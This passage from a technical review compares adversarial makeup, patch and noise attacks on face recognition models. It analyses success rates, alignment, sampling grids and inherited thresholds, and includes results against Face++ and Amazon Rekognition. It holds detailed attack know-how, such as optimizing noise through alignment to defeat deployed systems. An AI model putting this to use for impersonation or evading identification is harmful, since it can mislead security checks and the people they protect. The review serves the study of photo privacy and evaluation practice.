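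DiffAM also limits how much noise it adds before removing it. A diffusion model sets a picture's layout in the early, noisiest steps and adds fine detail in the last ones. With 60 steps of noise, most of the original layout remains and the model can still add makeup. FID was 26.1 at this setting, 32.5 with 100 steps and 47.3 with 200. At 200 steps, the subject's facial features had begun to change.

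The table gives Sun and colleagues' impersonation results in percent, followed by measures of image quality. The average covers four unseen models on two datasets.

| Method | Average success | FaceNet, CelebA-HQ | FID | PSNR | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered photographs | 4.6 | 1.1 | | | |
| Adv-Makeup | 14.7 | 1.4 | 4.2 | 34.5 | 0.985 |
| AMT-GAN | 52.8 | 16.6 | 34.4 | 19.5 | 0.787 |
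| CLIP2Protect | 64.9 | 41.7 | 37.1 | 19.4 | 0.603 |
| DiffAM | 77.9 | 64.7 | 26.1 | 20.5 | 0.886 |

DiffAM had the highest success rate and the best image quality of the three methods that change the whole face, which fits Lyu and colleagues' argument. CLIP2Protect fits it less well, because it had a higher success rate than AMT-GAN but scored worse on all three quality measures. Sun and colleagues measured image quality in their ablations but didn't report attack success, so the ablations can't show whether better makeup improved transfer.

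The quality scores may also come from different sets of photographs. A later paper on recoverable makeup lists the same AMT-GAN scores under the LADN dataset and the same CLIP2Protect scores under CelebA-HQ.

### Recoverable makeup

*Recoverable Facial Identity Protection via Adaptive Makeup Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, AAAI 2025) introduces RMT-GAN, which matches the target identity to the subject. Earlier methods assign each photograph a fixed target, who may look nothing like the subject. RMT-GAN compares the positions of 68 facial landmarks and picks a reference photograph at random from the 20% closest to the subject's. The person in that photograph supplies the makeup and is also the target identity, so the makeup loss and the attack loss no longer push the image towards two different people.

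With chosen targets, average success was 66.9 percent on CelebA-HQ and 88.9 percent on LADN. With the usual fixed targets, it fell to about 41.6 and 56.1 percent, slightly below the 44.9 and 60.8 percent that Liu and colleagues list for AMT-GAN. The improvement therefore came from the choice of target, not from a stronger generator. Unaltered photographs already matched the chosen targets more often than the fixed ones (11.9 versus 3.0 percent on LADN), so part of the improvement existed before the attack. An easier target is fine for someone protecting a photograph, but it doesn't help an attacker who has to pass as a particular person.

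A second network makes the attack "recoverable" by removing it, so that a system the user trusts can still recognize the face. After recovery, photographs matched the target identity about as rarely as the originals had. Against MobileFace, for example, the match rate was 17.2 percent, compared with 19.4 percent before the attack. The impersonation had therefore disappeared, but these rates don't measure whether the recovered photograph matches its own subject again, which a trusted system would need. Anyone who obtained the recovery network might also be able to undo the protection.

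### Edits beyond makeup

Flux-Guard (June 2026) combines the attack with text-driven face editing. Users can ask for pink eye shadow, but also for glasses, closed eyes or purple-red hair, so it isn't strictly a makeup method. It runs FLUX, a diffusion-type model, for 25 steps. The first 20 make the edit, and during the last five the method repeatedly adjusts the latent representation to bring the image closer to the target identity on three surrogate models.

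The weight of the attack depends on how much it has already changed the picture. With p for the perceptual difference between the edited picture with and without the attack, the weight is

w = 0.05 + 0.95 / (1 + exp(20 · (p − 0.3))).

The weight falls from almost 1 at p = 0 to 0.525 at p = 0.3 and about 0.07 at p = 0.5, so the attack weakens once the damage becomes visible. Without this adjustment, the success rate on CelebA-HQ fell from 62.9 to 46.5 percent against FaceNet and from 85.4 to 75.5 percent against IR152. A separate test showed that the losses compete, since giving more weight to the perceptual term produced better pictures but fewer successful attacks.

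Flux-Guard averaged 86.5 percent success on CelebA-HQ and 75.6 percent on LADN, compared with 75.9 and 70.2 percent for DiffAM in the same table. The table's AMT-GAN results appear to be copied from Hu and colleagues, whose published figures they match to within a tenth of a point. But the unaltered photographs in the Flux-Guard experiment matched the target on MobileFace 23.1 percent of the time, compared with 12.7 percent in Hu and colleagues' test. Some of Flux-Guard's lead over AMT-GAN may therefore come from easier photographs.

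Wang and colleagues also ran an identification test, in which the collection contained another picture of each subject and four target identities. An attack succeeded only if the target ranked first. Average success was 58.5 percent for Flux-Guard and 33.0 percent for DiffAM, both much lower than when the similarity only had to exceed a threshold. In many of the failed cases, the subject probably ranked above the target.

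### Faults in generated makeup

Adversarial makeup avoids the graininess of bounded noise but can leave other visible flaws. According to Hu and colleagues, Adv-Makeup leaves sharp margins around the eyes despite its blending losses. Methods that redraw the whole image avoid these margins but can alter the hair and background. AMT-GAN sometimes adds false shadows or uneven eye shadow, or shifts facial features slightly out of place.

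AMT-GAN produces better-looking images and stronger attacks with pictures of women than of men, which Hu and colleagues attribute to the gender imbalance in the training data. Sun and colleagues say that DiffAM also works on men. Wang and colleagues point out that even well-made makeup can attract attention, so whether viewers accept it as normal depends on the style and on who is wearing it.

Standard quality measures miss some of these faults. Liu and colleagues asked 25 people to give pictures from three methods a score out of 100. Adv-Makeup had by far the best FID, PSNR and SSIM but the lowest average score, at 55.1, compared with 62.8 for AMT-GAN and 83.3 for RMT-GAN. The scores covered the effectiveness of the makeup transfer as well as naturalness, which put Adv-Makeup at a disadvantage because it paints only eye shadow. Still, they suggest an obvious flaw in a small area can bother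 viewers more than a smooth change to the whole face.

A generator may also change who the subject appears to be. If it moves the eyes, narrows the face or changes the apparent age, the recognition model may be correct when it identifies a different person. An attack success rate doesn't distinguish these cases from real recognition errors, so the evaluation also needs a test with human viewers.

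### Visible style or hidden noise

Experiments suggest that the style of makeup has little effect on whether the attack succeeds. When Sun and colleagues transferred makeup from five different references, DiffAM's average success rate stayed between 76.0 and 79.1 percent. Hu and colleagues found a similarly weak effect with ten references. If a particular style of lipstick and eye shadow made people resemble the target identity, success should have varied more between references.

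Visible makeup may not be necessary. EFPP, a 2025 diffusion method designed to preserve the face's appearance, averaged 78.2 percent on CelebA-HQ in Wang and colleagues' table, slightly more than DiffAM. Flux-Guard also separates the visible edit from the attack, making the edit first and then adding the attack. These comparisons lack a control that applies the same makeup from the same generator without the attack loss.

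If the style doesn't carry the attack, the generator may be hiding faint noise in the picture, or it may be making broader changes to shape and shading. Shapira, Cohen and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *STYLEAT*, a paper from September 2026, with two methods that edit faces through a generator's latent space. Neither is strictly makeup, and both aim at dodging. DiffPrivate edits the latent representation of a diffusion model. BoundStyle, which the researchers designed themselves, edits that of StyleGAN3. It first finds a latent vector l that reproduces the photograph, then looks for a change δ, no longer than a limit β, that minimizes

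cos( f(G(l + δ)), f(r) ),

where f is the surrogate and r another picture of the subject. Everything in the result has to pass through the face generator, so BoundStyle can't freely adjust individual pixels.

The researchers filtered the finished pictures before recognition, using methods such as blurring and JPEG compression. On DiffPrivate's pictures, these filters raised a ResNet model's recognition rate by up to 31.5 percentage points. DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a diffusion model, raised the rate by up to 36.6 points. On BoundStyle's pictures, the ordinary filters raised it by at most 6.0 points, and DiffPure lowered it. BoundStyle's changes were also smoother, with over 90 percent of their energy in a frequency range about half as wide as DiffPrivate's. DiffPrivate evidently relied partly on faint noise, while BoundStyle changed features such as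 age, lighting, head pose and face width.

BoundStyle also transferred better than DiffPrivate by Shapira and colleagues' measure, which divides the success rate on unseen models by the success rate on the surrogate. Averaged over seven models, BoundStyle's ratio was 0.76 on the LFW photographs and 0.86 on the VGG-Face photographs, compared with 0.43 and 0.68 for DiffPrivate. Giving DiffPrivate fewer steps to reduce overfitting didn't help.

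A higher ratio doesn't always mean more successful attacks, because DiffPrivate fooled its surrogates more often. Multiplying each ratio by the average success on the surrogates gives a rough estimate of success on unseen models. On LFW, this is about 41 percent for BoundStyle and 28 percent for DiffPrivate. BoundStyle's advantage disappears on VGG-Face, where the estimate is 54 percent for BoundStyle and 57 percent for DiffPrivate.

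Its edits may also transfer because they change who the subject appears to be. In a survey, 181 people correctly matched about 85 percent of unaltered pairs. At the strength used in the transfer tests, they matched only 33.2 percent of BoundStyle's pictures to the right person and 47.0 percent of DiffPrivate's. The surrogates still recognized about 46 percent of the BoundStyle pictures on LFW and 37 percent on VGG-Face, so the edits misled people about as much as they misled the models. Even at BoundStyle's lowest setting, human accuracy was only 64.8 percent, while the surrogates recognized more than 90 percent of faces on LFW. An edit that makes the face look like someone else should transfer well, because any good recognition model will detect the difference, but it defeats the purpose of posting a recognizable photograph.

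A diffusion model can hide noise in a picture that looks cleanly edited, so DiffAM might do so too, but these results don't settle whether it does. Fragile noise would help AMT-GAN and RMT-GAN less because they are trained with resizing and added noise. Wang and colleagues also report that Flux-Guard kept a high success rate after JPEG compression, two other filters and DiffPure, so an attack built on a diffusion-type model is not necessarily fragile.

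Some defenses also work against smooth edits. In a defense called StyleAT, Shapira and colleagues fine-tuned recognition models on weak BoundStyle edits combined with pixel noise. When the attacker computed the edits on the original ResNet, the fine-tuned version recognized up to 33.3 percentage points more of the BoundStyle pictures and up to 50.9 points more of the DiffPrivate pictures, although it had not trained on DiffPrivate. A protected photograph may stay online for years, and when recognition models improve, its owner can't update the copies that others have already collected.

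## How cropping, resampling and thresholds alter the measured success

Some of the noise attacks above were tested on both whole photographs that had been shrunk and aligned face crops, and their success rates were usually lower on the crops. Parlayıcı and colleagues investigated why. Their paper is a preprint, and one of the attacks they test, SSM-Attack, is their own. But much of their work involves rescoring existing image files under different conditions, so others should be able to check it once the promised code is released.

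### What thirteen evaluations gave the model

A review of thirteen protection methods published from 2021 to 2026 examined their evaluation code, or the attack code or paper for the three that had no public evaluation script. Seven of the methods shrink the whole photograph to the model's input size, although one of these, Adv-Makeup, starts from photographs that were already aligned. Four crop the photograph to the box that a face detector draws around the face, then resize the crop. One doesn't document what it does. Only TIP-IM, from 2021, finds the facial landmarks and aligns the face as deployed systems do.

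Cropping can vary even within a single project. For their 2025 method, Salar and colleagues use a detector's box to test impersonation but the whole photograph to test dodging. Results from different papers are even harder to compare. Two papers that scored AMT-GAN on CelebA-HQ with the same four thresholds reported success rates of 77.0 and 53.3 percent against IRSE50, and neither explains the choice that produced the gap.

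### Scoring the same files twice

To measure the effect of alignment, Parlayıcı and colleagues altered 1,000 portraits from the FFHQ collection and ran the same files through both front ends. They set a separate threshold for each front end at a false-accept rate of 1 percent. As before, they computed the noise on three of four models and tested dodging on the fourth.

MI-FGSM's success rate fell from 54.8 percent on whole photographs to 24.4 percent on aligned crops. The success rate of SSM-Attack, which gives each pixel its own noise limit, fell only from 92.9 to 86.0 percent. On 150 photographs from CelebA-HQ, MI-FGSM's rate fell from 72.3 to 34.3 percent and SSM-Attack's fell from 97.8 to 89.3 percent.

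How much success MI-FGSM loses to alignment depends on how the attacker prepared the surrogates' inputs. In the main test, the inputs to FaceNet were normalized for a different network, and alignment removed 56 percent of the attack's success. When the inputs were prepared correctly for every surrogate, alignment removed 36 percent.

An aligned front end differs from plain shrinking in several ways, so the researchers introduced the differences one at a time on 300 photographs. They first removed the noise outside the region the aligned crop covers. Then they resampled that region at the aligned crop's scale, rotated it, and finally took the landmarks from the altered photograph instead of the original. The table shows the percentage-point change in success at each step.

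| Step | MI-FGSM | SSM-Attack, uniform limit | SSM-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise outside the crop | −4.7 | −3.6 | −0.4 |
| Resample at the aligned scale | −26.6 | −17.8 | −9.5 |
| Rotate | −1.5 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| Use landmarks from the altered photograph | +1.8 | +4.4 | +3.8 |
| Total | −30.9 | −17.3 | −6.6 |

Resampling caused most of the loss in measured success. Cropping discards 39 percent of the picture but had little effect, especially on SSM-Attack, which puts 97 percent of its noise energy inside the crop. The last step helped the attacker, because the noise moved the detected landmarks by about 2.6 pixels and the resulting misalignment made recognition harder. Each step's measured effect depends on the order of the steps and includes the change from recalibrating the threshold each time, so the results are better read as a ranking than as exact amounts.

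### Fine noise and the sampling grid

Shrinking a picture from 256 to 112 pixels means sampling it at 112 evenly spaced positions in each direction. If those positions move, noise that changes sharply from one pixel to the next can have a different effect.

An attack might change the pixels in a row by +16 and −16 alternately. If the software halves the row by keeping every second pixel, the model receives a uniform change of +16. If the sampling positions move by one pixel, it receives −16 everywhere, the reverse of what the attacker intended. If they move by half a pixel and the software averages neighbors, the changes cancel. Smooth noise that is positive for eight pixels and negative for the next eight would be almost unaffected by any of these shifts.

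Parlayıcı and colleagues moved the sampling positions in 200 photographs by half an output pixel, or about 1.14 pixels of the original, without changing the scale or the crop. MI-FGSM's success fell from 66.0 to 10.5 percent on IR152 and from 47.5 to 3.0 percent on IRSE50. SSM-Attack lost at most 3.5 points on any model. To check that fine detail was responsible, they also computed MI-FGSM noise on coarser grids and enlarged it. The shift lowered success by an average of 30.0 points for noise computed at the full 256 pixels, 4.5 points at 128 and 1.2 points at 64.

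Tests on whole photographs can therefore also exaggerate transfer. IR152, IRSE50 and MobileFace all take 112-pixel inputs, so they sample a shrunken photograph at the same positions. Noise tuned to those positions on two of the models has an advantage on the third that is unrelated to how the models recognize faces. FaceNet takes 160-pixel inputs, and MI-FGSM lost only 11 points on it from the half-pixel shift. When the researchers made FaceNet use the other models' grid, its loss from alignment rose from 9.5 to 28.5 points.

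Smooth noise can instead lose success when the size of the face changes. In FFHQ photographs, alignment leaves the face about 1.28 times as large as plain shrinking does, so the noise reaches the model at a different size from the one the attacker computed it for. In a test that varied only the size of the face, SSM-Attack's success on IR152 fell from 95.3 percent at the original size to 71.0 percent at 1.28 times that size and 52.3 percent at 1.47 times. On FaceNet it was still 92.0 percent at the largest size. MI-FGSM had already lost most of its success before any enlargement, because the aligned crop uses different sampling positions, and enlarging the face made little further difference.

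SSM-Attack's noise is both smooth and concentrated on the face. To separate the two properties, the researchers ran one attack in four versions, computing the noise at either 256 or 64 pixels and either spreading it evenly or concentrating it on the face. All four versions had an average limit of 16. The table gives the losses in percentage points.

| Noise | Loss from alignment | Loss from half-pixel shift |
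|---|---|---|
| Fine, even | 21.7 | 31.2 |
| Fine, concentrated | 6.9 | 16.6 |
| Smooth, even | 9.8 | 0.4 |
| Smooth, concentrated | 4.2 | 0.2 |

Smoothing almost eliminated the loss from the shift, while concentrating the noise did most to reduce the loss from alignment. The second result is less clear because the concentrated noise peaked at 32 and already succeeded on more than 90 percent of whole photographs. Many of those photographs were probably so far past the threshold that a moderate loss of effect didn't change the outcome.

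The half-pixel shift lowered impersonation success by only 2.0 points for AMT-GAN and 1.2 points for DiffAM, from starting rates of about 14 and 15 percent, whereas MI-FGSM lost about half of its success. A plausible reason for the small losses is that makeup generators change color and shading over many neighboring pixels at once. AMT-GAN also trains with random resizing, which penalizes changes that depend on one pixel grid. The result is some evidence that DiffAM doesn't rely mainly on hidden pixel-level noise, though the researchers didn't measure the frequency content of either method's images.

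A patch with large, plain shapes should survive a half-pixel shift and one with fine texture might not, but the study did not test any patches.

### Boxes, detectors and interpolation

In tests by Parlayıcı and colleagues on a MobileFaceNet trained on newer data, noise computed on whole photographs succeeded 74.7 percent of the time on whole photographs, 20.0 percent on aligned crops and 10.0 percent on crops made from the detector's box. The researchers had expected the rate for the detector's box to fall between the other two. Changing the resolution of the aligned crop or widening it slightly made little difference. A public face recognition library's detector, aligner and recognition model also gave a rate of 20.0 percent, so the loss on aligned crops doesn't come from a quirk of the researchers' alignment code.

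Bounding boxes also vary between detectors. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) tested seven detectors on 3,000 CelebA-HQ pictures of 300 people. They used three noise attacks: MI-FGSM, TIP-IM and LowKey (a 2021 tool for protecting photographs). The attacks and the target system used the same ArcFace model, so any loss in attack success came from preprocessing.

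Dodging succeeded almost every time when the attack and the system used the same face detector. LowKey noise succeeded only 22 percent of the time when it was computed with the CenterFace detector and tested with OpenCV's. Other pairs of detectors were much more compatible. For example, noise computed with MTCNN worked on 98 to 99 percent of pictures when the system used RetinaFace, whose face boxes are similar.

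The interpolation method, the formula that calculates new pixel values during resizing, had little effect. LowKey's pictures had an average similarity to the originals of between −0.45 and −0.59 for every combination of four methods. This is consistent with the grid results, because changing the formula doesn't change the region or its scale. The exception was MI-FGSM noise computed with nearest-neighbor interpolation, which copies the closest pixel. It left similarities of 0.87 to 0.99 whichever method the system used, so that version of the attack hardly worked.

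The noise also shifts the detector's box slightly, leaving a 93 or 94 percent overlap with the original box (shared area divided by combined area). This shift raised the similarity between LowKey's pictures and the originals from −0.58 to −0.30, which weakened the attack. In the decomposition above, a shift in the landmarks had helped the attacker, but that noise had never been fitted to the aligned crop. Croft and colleagues computed their noise for a particular box, so moving the box made the noise fit less well.

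Croft and colleagues address this problem by varying the detector and the resizing while computing the noise. This raised the success of LowKey noise from 66 to 90 percent when tested with OpenCV's detector. The strength of the noise is uncertain because they report limits of 8 and 12 but a PSNR of about 12.5 decibels, whereas even the largest change allowed by a limit of 12 would give about 27 decibels. They also used photographs that were already aligned and did not study the effect of alignment.

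### The inherited thresholds

Ten of the thirteen methods use the same four thresholds, one for each standard test model. Parlayıcı and colleagues traced them to Adv-Makeup's code from July 2021, which labels them as thresholds for a false-accept rate of 1 percent. None of the papers explains how they were calculated. Later projects copied them to six decimal places, even when their models received a different kind of input.

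A threshold is correct only for the front end used to calibrate it. Whole photographs of different people often have similar backgrounds and framing, which makes their embeddings more alike than those of aligned faces. Keeping the false-accept rate at 1 percent therefore requires a higher threshold. The researchers calculated the correct thresholds from 500 unaltered FFHQ photographs.

| Model | Inherited threshold | Correct for aligned crops | Correct for whole photographs | False accepts with inherited threshold, aligned | False accepts with inherited threshold, whole |
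|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IR152 | 0.167 | 0.179 | 0.202 | 1.41% | 2.32% |
| IRSE50 | 0.241 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 1.82% | 3.67% |
| FaceNet | 0.409 | 0.467 | 0.483 | 2.04% | 2.38% |
| MobileFace | 0.302 | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.79% | 5.36% |

The inherited thresholds are roughly right for aligned crops and too low for whole photographs. FFHQ doesn't label its subjects, so two of the photographs could show the same person. The researchers repeated the test on 500 labeled people from CelebA-HQ and found the same pattern, with false-accept rates of 0.5 to 2.0 percent on aligned crops and 1.5 to 8.9 percent on whole photographs.

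A lower threshold makes dodging harder and impersonation easier, so tests on whole photographs with the inherited thresholds, which are too low, understate the success of dodging and overstate that of impersonation. If MobileFace gives an altered photograph a similarity of 0.35 to its own subject, the dodge succeeds at the correct threshold of 0.402 but fails at the inherited 0.302. If the 0.35 is instead the similarity to a target identity, the impersonation succeeds only at the inherited threshold.

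The threshold had inflated the makeup results, and correcting it roughly halved them. On whole photographs, with the same images and front end, AMT-GAN's impersonation success fell from 30.2 to 14.1 percent and DiffAM's from 31.6 to 14.7 percent. Switching to aligned crops then made no clear difference to AMT-GAN, which lost another 1.3 points, within the margin of error. DiffAM gained 8.1 points, almost all of them on MobileFace. Alignment weakens dodging noise, but it did not clearly weaken either makeup attack in these impersonation tests.

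These results are reproductions, and the DiffAM one is far below the original. Sun and colleagues reported an average success rate of 75.79 percent on CelebA-HQ, but the reproduction reached only 31.6 percent at the same inherited thresholds. Scoring the same reproduced images with the released DiffAM code gave 30.8 percent, so the difference must come from how the images were generated rather than how they were scored.

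Sun and colleagues averaged over five makeup references, while the released code uses one by default. Parlayıcı and colleagues tried all five with one target identity, which raised average success from 33.8 to 40.0 percent, still nearly 36 points below the published result. Average success ranged from 33.8 to 52.8 percent across the five references, compared with a range of only about three points in the original experiments. The reproduction may have missed an undocumented setting, or the published result may depend on favorable conditions. Until someone resolves the discrepancy, neither the published nor the reproduced figure is a safe estimate of DiffAM's strength.

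### A comparison that needs no threshold

Success rates have another drawback when the aim is to compare front ends. They change only when a photograph crosses the threshold. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore also report the *paired cosine shift*. For each altered photograph, they compute its similarity to the unaltered original through each front end, then subtract:

Δcos = cos_whole − cos_aligned.

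A negative value means that the attack is weaker on the aligned crop than the test on the whole photograph suggested.

Suppose IRSE50 gives an altered photograph a similarity to the original of 0.25 when tested on the whole photograph and 0.36 when tested on the aligned crop. Then Δcos is 0.25 − 0.36 = −0.11. The photograph dodges recognition in the first test, where the correct threshold is 0.311, but not in the second, where it is 0.271. A photograph that goes from 0.05 to 0.16 has the same Δcos but dodges recognition in both tests, and one that goes from 0.60 to 0.71 fails in both. Alignment weakened the attack equally on all three photographs, but only the first affects the difference in success rates between the tests.

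As the noise limit ε rose from 8 to 32, the amount by which alignment reduced MI-FGSM's success rate grew from 2.7 points to 22.2, then fell to 5.2. The attack's average Δcos stayed between −0.028 and −0.037. Alignment therefore had a nearly constant effect on similarity, but it lowered the success rate sharply only when many photographs were close to the threshold.

Δcos also differs between the two kinds of noise. Aligning the face enlarges it by factors of 1.28 on FFHQ, 1.31 on CelebA-HQ and 1.10 on LADN. SSM-Attack's Δcos was −0.063, −0.075 and −0.011 respectively, so it lost little on LADN, where the face barely changed size. MI-FGSM's was similar on all three, at −0.134, −0.126 and −0.112, as one would expect if any change of sampling grid ruins the noise.

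Those averages leave out MobileFace, which behaves differently. On FFHQ, SSM-Attack's shift was +0.136 on MobileFace but negative on the other three models, and including MobileFace brings the average to −0.013. MobileFace is also the model whose similarities between strangers change most when the input is aligned. Adjusting for that change removes about half of the discrepancy for ordinary attacks, roughly as much as in a simulation where it was the only cause. For the attacks optimized through alignment, described below, the adjustment removes only 15 percent, and the discrepancy remains unexplained. Δcos measures how far the similarity moves, but without a threshold it can't be used to predict how many people a system would fail to recognize.

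### How TIP-IM changed rank

TIP-IM computes its noise on the aligned crop and then pastes the result back into the photograph. If noise works best on the input it was computed for, TIP-IM should do better on aligned crops than on whole photographs. Parlayıcı and colleagues recorded this prediction before testing it, and it was correct. TIP-IM's dodging success was 42.9 percent on aligned crops and 17.8 percent on whole photographs.

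On whole photographs, TIP-IM came last of four noise attacks, 42 points behind MI-FGSM. On aligned crops it passed MI-FGSM, which scored 38.3 percent, and came close to the translation-invariant attack at 46.8 percent, even though its ε was 12 and the others' was 16. With the same ε and number of steps for all four, TIP-IM's Δcos was +0.184, while the others' ranged from −0.046 to +0.006. It still used more computation, because it compares ten candidate identities at every step. The version tested also differed from the published one in its pool of identities and number of surrogates, so the direction of the change is more reliable than the rates.

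### Optimizing through alignment

Other attacks can also compute their noise for an aligned input. At each step, the attacker aligns the current picture, gives the crop to the surrogates and traces the gradient back through the alignment to the original pixels. This works because rotating and scaling a picture only takes weighted averages of its pixels. LowKey computed its noise this way in 2021, but most later methods have not.

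The version by Parlayıcı and colleagues moves the landmarks randomly by a pixel or two at each step, because different detectors place them differently. Each step also has a 50 percent chance of using the whole photograph instead of the aligned crop. On aligned crops, this version raised MI-FGSM's success from 24.4 to 74.6 percent and SSM-Attack's from 86.0 to 98.2 percent. MI-FGSM's ε stayed at 16, and its SSIM hardly changed, from 0.641 to 0.633. Much of this noise's weakness in a realistic test therefore came from computing it on the wrong input rather than from the ε bound.

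Varying the picture's scale, without any landmarks, gave about half of SSM-Attack's gain. Using only aligned crops gave higher success on aligned crops than the mixed approach, but much lower success on whole photographs. The mixed approach makes sense when the attacker doesn't know which front end a system uses.

The four standard models date from 2016 to 2019, and each had been a surrogate in at least one of the attacks. The researchers therefore also scored the files on three newer models that no attack had used. Each cell gives dodging success in percent on whole photographs, then on aligned crops.

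| Attack | ResNet-50 | MobileFaceNet | ResNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 31.1 → 0.6 | 58.9 → 5.9 | 32.6 → 0.7 |
| MI-FGSM, optimized through alignment | 48.8 → 38.6 | 66.9 → 62.2 | 54.8 → 42.0 |
| SSM-Attack | 69.0 → 25.8 | 91.3 → 73.1 | 66.2 → 20.5 |
| SSM-Attack, optimized through alignment | 91.0 → 81.6 | 96.1 → 97.5 | 91.9 → 78.4 |

On aligned crops, plain MI-FGSM was almost useless against these models, and SSM-Attack's success rate fell far more than it had against the older ones. Optimizing through alignment recovered most of the loss. Success still depended on how the photographs were framed, and the ordinary SSM-Attack succeeded on 86 to 100 percent of aligned crops from LADN, where alignment changes the size of the face least.

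Two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon Rekognition, gave similar results on about 100 photographs. Both align faces internally. The Face++ column uses a threshold calibrated to a 1 percent false-accept rate, and the Rekognition column uses Amazon's documented match threshold, a similarity score of 80. The first two columns show success against IR152 for comparison.

| Attack | IR152, whole | IR152, aligned | Face++ | Rekognition |
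|---|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 72.0 | 13.0 | 13.1 | 8.0 |
| MI-FGSM, optimized through alignment | 76.0 | 65.0 | 56.6 | 54.0 |
| SSM-Attack | 100.0 | 72.0 | 61.6 | 18.0 |
| SSM-Attack, optimized through alignment | 99.0 | 99.0 | 88.9 | 74.0 |

The aligned test predicted the results on both services better than the whole-photograph test did, but it still greatly overestimated SSM-Attack's success on Rekognition. The services use different recognition models as well as different front ends, so these gaps can't be attributed to alignment alone. Rekognition's threshold is also hard to compare with the others. No pair of different people in the test scored above 10, so every threshold from 10 to 90 gave a measured false-accept rate of zero.

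All of these dodging rates come from comparing a photograph with its own original, which is a demanding test for the attack. The researchers repeated the test on CelebA-HQ with up to nine other photographs of each subject and counted a dodge only if none of them matched. On aligned crops, MI-FGSM succeeded 64.6 percent of the time, compared with 37.2 percent against the originals. The attack does better overall in this more realistic comparison, but alignment still lowered its success rate by 27.5 points, so the front end matters here too.

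### Impersonation without dodging

The makeup studies mostly report impersonation, even when their purpose is to protect photographs. Sun and colleagues say they chose impersonation for more efficient protection.

Because of the geometry of embeddings, a photograph altered in this way probably still matches its own subject. In the earlier invented example, a man's snapshot had a similarity of 0.05 to a stranger, and the attack had to rotate its embedding by about 15 degrees to reach the threshold of 0.30. The altered snapshot's similarity to the original would still be cos 15°, or about 0.97, so the system would match it to both the man and the stranger.

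*Rethinking Impersonation and Dodging Attacks on Face Recognition Systems* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls such pictures "multi-identity samples" and measures how often impersonation noise also achieves dodging. The tests used the input-diversity attack with ε = 10, MobileFace as the surrogate and photographs from LFW. On MobileFace itself, 99.2 percent of the altered photographs no longer matched the attacker. On the unseen models, impersonation succeeded 25.6 percent of the time on average, but only 2.2 percent of the photographs dodged IR152 and 18.2 percent dodged FaceNet. With full access to a model, the attack can move the embedding far enough that the photograph no longer matches the attacker. In transfer, the embedding moves less, so the photograph may match the target while still matching the attacker.

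Zhou and colleagues used a strict false-accept rate of 0.1 percent. This requires a high threshold, which makes dodging easier, so the threshold doesn't explain the poor dodging results.

Adding a dodging term to the attack's objective raised dodging success somewhat, to 3.9 percent on IR152 and 26.5 percent on FaceNet. Dodging and impersonation must share the same limited noise, so the researchers developed Adv-Pruning. It removes the smallest changes, which contribute least to impersonation, and fills the freed pixels with noise that favors dodging. Replacing a fifth of the changes raised dodging success to 5.4 and 32.5 percent, while impersonation success stayed at about 26 percent.

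These experiments used only bounded noise, so the rates don't apply to makeup. AMT-GAN and DiffAM change the face more visibly, which may move the embedding further from the subject, but their impersonation scores don't measure this. Someone deciding whether to post a protected photograph would need to know how often it still matches their other pictures, at a threshold calibrated for aligned faces.

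## The three attacks compared under shared protocols

Five papers from 2021 to 2026 each test at least two of the three attacks on the same photographs. All five measure impersonation, and each includes a method its own researchers developed. Only two include patches, and their results conflict on whether patches or makeup transfer better.

### The published results

The papers on Adv-Makeup (Yin and colleagues), AMT-GAN (Hu and colleagues), DiffAM (Sun and colleagues) and Flux-Guard (Wang and colleagues) use the same four recognition models, IR152, IRSE50, FaceNet and MobileFace. Each test uses three models as surrogates and the fourth as the unseen model, with the inherited thresholds. Li and colleagues, who developed the inpainting patch, use ArcFace as the only surrogate and test on CosFace, MobileFace and FaceNet. They set each threshold at the value that best separates same-person pairs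 from different-person pairs.

The table shows the best noise, patch and makeup method in each paper, with its average impersonation success rate (%) over the unseen models. "Own" marks a method that the paper's researchers developed. The protocols differ, so the rates can be compared only within a row.

| Paper and photographs | Noise | Patch | Makeup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues, LFW | PGD, 9.5 | Adv-Hat, 10.6 | Adv-Makeup (own), 13.2 |
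| Yin and colleagues, LADN | MI-FGSM, 29.1 | Adv-Hat, 24.0 | Adv-Makeup (own), 44.8 |
| Hu and colleagues, CelebA-HQ | TIP-IM, 45.3 | not tested | AMT-GAN (own), 44.9 |
| Hu and colleagues, LADN | TIP-IM, 54.9 | not tested | AMT-GAN (own), 60.8 |
| Li and colleagues, LFW | MI-FGSM, 15.8 | Adv-Inpainting (own), 39.7 | Adv-Makeup, 13.8 |
| Li and colleagues, CelebA | C&W, 13.6 | Adv-Inpainting (own), 39.3 | Adv-Makeup, 15.2 |
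| Sun and colleagues, CelebA-HQ | TIP-IM, 45.3 | not tested | DiffAM (own), 75.8 |
| Sun and colleagues, LADN | TIP-IM, 54.9 | not tested | DiffAM (own), 80.0 |
| Wang and colleagues, CelebA-HQ | TIP-IM, 53.1 | not tested | DiffAM, 75.9 |
| Wang and colleagues, LADN | TIP-IM, 41.5 | not tested | DiffAM, 70.2 |

PGD is essentially the iterative attack without momentum. C&W (2017) penalizes the size of the perturbation while searching for it. Adv-Hat puts a sticker on a hat. The table leaves out Flux-Guard and other edits that go beyond makeup.

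The rows from 2021 to 2023 are mainly of historical interest, because researchers have since developed much stronger noise and makeup attacks. The newest comparison, which Wang and colleagues published in June 2026, is also out of date on noise, since neither of its two noise methods is more recent than 2021. None of the five papers includes DPA, which greatly raised the success of bounded noise by using many surrogates, although its preprint appeared in 2024.

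### Adv-Makeup's lead and its reversal

Yin and colleagues used 1,000 pairs of different people from LFW and another 1,000 from LADN, where they paired each of 100 source faces with ten targets to impersonate. To make the comparison fair, they confined the noise to the region around the eyes that Adv-Makeup changes. Both attacks therefore cover the same area, but noise loses its main advantage, the ability to combine tiny changes across the whole picture.

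The patches were at a disadvantage too. They came from papers published between 2016 and 2019, and Yin and colleagues note that researchers had mostly used such patches with full access to the target model. It is also unclear whether the patches had three surrogates, because Yin and colleagues describe three training models for every test but say the competing methods kept their official settings. The paper gives no ε for the noise and no success rate for unaltered photographs. It also gives no image-quality scores, so its claim that Adv-Makeup is harder to notice rests on example pictures.

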